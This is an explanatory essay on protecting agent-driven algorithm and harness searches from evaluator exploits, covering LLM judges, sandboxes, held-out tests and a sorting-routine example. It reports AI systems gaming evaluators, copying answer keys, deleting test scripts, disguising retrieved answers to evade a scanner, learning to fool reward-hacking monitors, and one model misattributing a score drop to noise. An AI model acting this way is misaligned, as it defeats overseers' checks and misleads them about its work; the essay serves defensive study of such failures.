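A candidate that exploits the evaluator does more damage once it becomes a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system designed to prevent this. After each candidate is scored, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents.

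The team tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with a fixed budget of 40 million tokens and two runs for each set-up. In some set-ups, the proposer could also look up past attempts.

| Proposer | Candidates flagged | Candidates produced, with and without the check | Best valid score, with and without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex, with history | 16.6% | 568, 742 | 2.63110, 2.63599 |
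| GPT-5.2-codex, no history | 7.8% | 338, 452 | 2.63599, 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini, with history | 0% | 87, 90 | 2.61232, 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini, no history | 0% | 101, 110 | 2.62721, 2.63586 |

Without the check, the stronger model's runs reported impossible scores, above $10^{10}$, so the exploits were real. The weaker model's runs reported none, which fits the 0% in the table. This suggests the risk grows as proposers improve, although the comparison covers only two models on one problem.

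The check didn't improve the best packing in any of the four set-ups, and it left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but their table shows a tie in one set-up and a loss in the other. Two runs are too few to settle this, and the best packings are so close that there is little room for improvement. They also didn't measure how often the second agent was wrong, so some candidates may have been flagged wrongly.

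For the unchecked runs, the team simply discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best. A little geometry shows why this is safe. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so $\pi\sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

Any score above 2.88 must be false. Checking for such scores takes almost no compute, and no argument can change the result, but this check would miss an exploit that scored 2.7. An agent that reads the code could catch that exploit, so the two checks work better together.

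Another safeguard is to separate what the proposer may read from what it may write. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, had nine models improve the harness of an agent that searches the web, does office work and completes general tasks. To diagnose failures, the proposer could read the validation tasks, their answers and full records of the agent's attempts. It could write only to the harness and a scratch folder. The team prepared for three kinds of violation:

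| Violation | Control |
|---|---|
| The proposer passes validation answers to the agent or interferes with the scoring | The agent runs in a separate sandbox with a read-only copy of the harness and tasks without answers, and the scoring code stays outside |
| The agent finds the benchmark's answers online | A scanner checks everything that the web and shell tools return, and a confirmed match scores zero |
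| A model disguises what it retrieved to get past the scanner | Another model audits the complete record of each run, and affected attempts score zero |

Many of the tasks require searching the web, which rules out the simpler safeguard of blocking it. The scanner looks for known patterns, so rewording or encoding an answer can defeat it. One of the nine models, MiniMax M3, evaded the scanner, but the audit caught this. Huang and colleagues corrected the model's score, but they give no error rate for the audit.

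The sandbox doesn't stop the proposer from writing answers into the harness, as GEPA did when it copied an answer key into a research agent's prompts. The final test therefore uses 448 different tasks, on which copied answers are useless. None of these controls helps if the score measures the wrong thing.

### After the run

Held-out tests measure how much of the gain was luck or overfitting. They work best when the new cases come from different topics, and tests on harder tasks can also expose narrow rules that a limit on prompt length would discourage. The main drawback is that the search can't use the held-out cases. Wahi's largest test suite had 81 cases for the search and 19 held out. Scores rose by 11.1 points on the search cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the held-out ones. Rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case, though Wahi considers the scores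 good evidence that the gain was general.

Running the whole search with several random seeds shows whether the procedure works reliably or got one good result by luck. This multiplies the compute required. It can also mislead when the evaluator has a flaw, because the runs may all exploit that flaw and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

Scoring the winner with a different judge takes far fewer resources. It can show that a candidate won by matching the first judge's preferences, but it won't reveal a preference that both judges share, such as one for long answers.

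People should also read the winner and a sample of its outputs, because they are the most likely to realise that the score measures the wrong thing. If the winner is a prompt, they can often delete a hack once they find it, as Biddulph and Carroll had a model do. Reading takes time, so CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommended in 2025 that language models go through the records first. It found that the models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what to flag. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models, and while developing its rules it had people look at cases where the models disagreed.

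### Why held-out tests did poorly in EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* compared three ways to detect cheating by coding agents on 154 programming-contest problems: held-out tests, a record of any edits to the test files, and LLM judges that read the final programs. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but not the held-out ones, which numbered up to ten per problem.

On the 145 problems with clear rules, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two were outright hacks, and three were shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts passed every held-out test. Monitoring file edits mostly flagged Gemini for deleting the test script after it had solved the problem.

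The judges did much better. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes on these problems, and GPT-5 made one. But there were only 12 known cases of cheating. People reviewed few of the programs that no method had flagged, so an exploit that fooled every method would probably not appear in the figures. On the other nine problems, where the tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, even the best judges disagreed with the researchers several times.

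These results aren't evidence against using held-out tests to detect overfitting, because *EvilGenie* tested whether agents had cheated, and an artefact produced without cheating can still overfit. The agents also submitted only one program per problem, so the researchers weren't choosing the top scorer from many candidates, which may have scored well by luck. The held-out tests were a random part of the same test suite, so they often shared its gaps.

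In Lumer and colleagues' study, a judge would probably have flagged the answer key in the research agent's prompts, but only testing on new tasks could show how much of the gain would carry over to them.

### When the detector becomes the target

The main objection to detectors is that they are proxies too. Once a search uses a detector to filter candidates, it favours exploits that the detector misses. Suppose 10% of candidates exploit a flaw and the detector catches 95% of them. Each candidate then has a 0.5% chance of exploiting the flaw undetected, so a search with 500 candidates has a 92% chance of letting at least one through. Candidates derived from it will tend to inherit both the exploit and whatever hid it.

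The best evidence for the objection comes from reinforcement learning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on tasks with a loophole and penalised it whenever a monitor detected hacking. The monitors were accurate before training, but the model learned to write answers that they misjudged. One judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. So even a judge that was not used during a search is a less independent check on the result than it seems.

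Wahi sees the same danger in the system's own reviewer. When the reviewer rejects an edit, the proposer sees the objections and can try again up to three times. An edit that passes on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

One safeguard is to make the evaluator's errors random, on the reasoning that a search can learn to exploit only errors that follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time, and these worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Nobody can build an LLM judge whose errors are random, but an evaluator that tests programs can come close. If it generates new random inputs for every candidate, the search can't learn which inputs to expect.

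Stronger judges also help. In the same study, they lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had done about equally well beforehand. Rewriting a judge's instructions may help less. Wahi rewrote a scoring guide four times without improving the judge's agreement with the reference ratings. Having the judge write out its reasoning before giving a score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, most of the reference ratings came from another model.

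A third safeguard is to remove flagged candidates without explaining why, so that the proposer has less to learn from. The evidence is mixed. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, the model stopped learning to hide from monitors that read its internal activity, but the change brought no benefit with LLM judges. Even if the proposer gets no explanation, selection can still favour exploits that go undetected.

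Making legitimate progress easier may be more effective. On Wong and colleagues' easiest set of problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. For text optimisation, these results are a reason to start from a working program and give partial credit for real improvements.

The objection is right that no detector should be the only safeguard against exploits. It is less clear how quickly a text search would find ways around one. Wong and colleagues' longer training runs produced about 100,000 answers each and changed the model's weights, while Vesper's searches produced at most a few hundred candidates and left the weights alone. These differences should slow evasion, but a capable proposer might learn to evade a detector in far fewer attempts. A direct test would run the same text search with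 and without a detector and have people count the exploits in the final results.

### A search for a faster sorting routine

*EvilGenie* recounts an early failure by GenProg, an older system that evolved programs without a language model. On a sorting task, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so the empty list passed.

The evaluator therefore needs two conditions. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ with $n$ items,

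$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

and every value must appear in $y$ exactly as often as in $x$. The easiest way to check both is to compare $y$ with the output of a trusted routine. The timing needs rules too:

- Use a new list for every timing, so that a candidate can't store an earlier answer.
- Copy the output into an ordinary list before stopping the clock, so that a candidate can't put off the sorting until someone reads the result.
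- Give the worst score to a wrong answer, a crash or a timeout.
- Investigate any time shorter than it takes to read the list once, because a correct routine has to look at every item.

The lists, the timer and the trusted routine should run in a separate process that the candidate can't reach. The proposer can read the candidate's timings and the training lists the candidate got wrong, but it can write only the routine. Before the search, someone should submit a few cheats, such as a routine that returns an empty list and one that returns the input unchanged. The next step is a trial with 50 candidates, after which a person should read the fastest few.

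For very short lists, the company can prove that a routine is correct. A routine for eight numbers that always makes the same sequence of comparisons and swaps will sort every list if it sorts all $2^8 = 256$ lists of zeros and ones. This theorem is called the zero-one principle. It doesn't apply to routines that choose their next comparison based on earlier results, so those still need random tests.

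The company should hold back real lists from a later week, along with lists that are empty, reversed, very long or full of repeated numbers. Order numbers often arrive nearly sorted, and a routine that exploits this may be very slow on a reversed list, which matters only if the company will have to sort such lists. The company should also time the whole program, because sorting may be only a small part of the running time.

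Timings vary, so a small gain may be luck. If the standard error of each timing is 2%, the best of 200 equally fast routines will look about 5.5% faster by chance. The company should time the top ten again on new lists and count only the gain that remains. It can end the search when each new record beats the last by no more than the timing noise.

The system should save the best version automatically. In *Evo-Bench*, Qwen3.6-27B reached a validation score of 49.7 and then made further changes, one of which crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It submitted a version that had scored 45.4. It attributed the drop mostly to noise, although scores for identical code had varied by only 2.2 points.

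A sudden large gain is a reason to pause the search straight away. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on one programming benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend. Scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, and the team soon found that the model could exploit old versions of the code left in the test environment. If the sorting routine becomes five times faster in one step, someone should read it before the search builds on it.

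The company should use the held-out lists only once, to test the routine it intends to adopt. If that routine fails, the company can keep the old one or search again, but it will need new held-out lists to test the next routine it selects.
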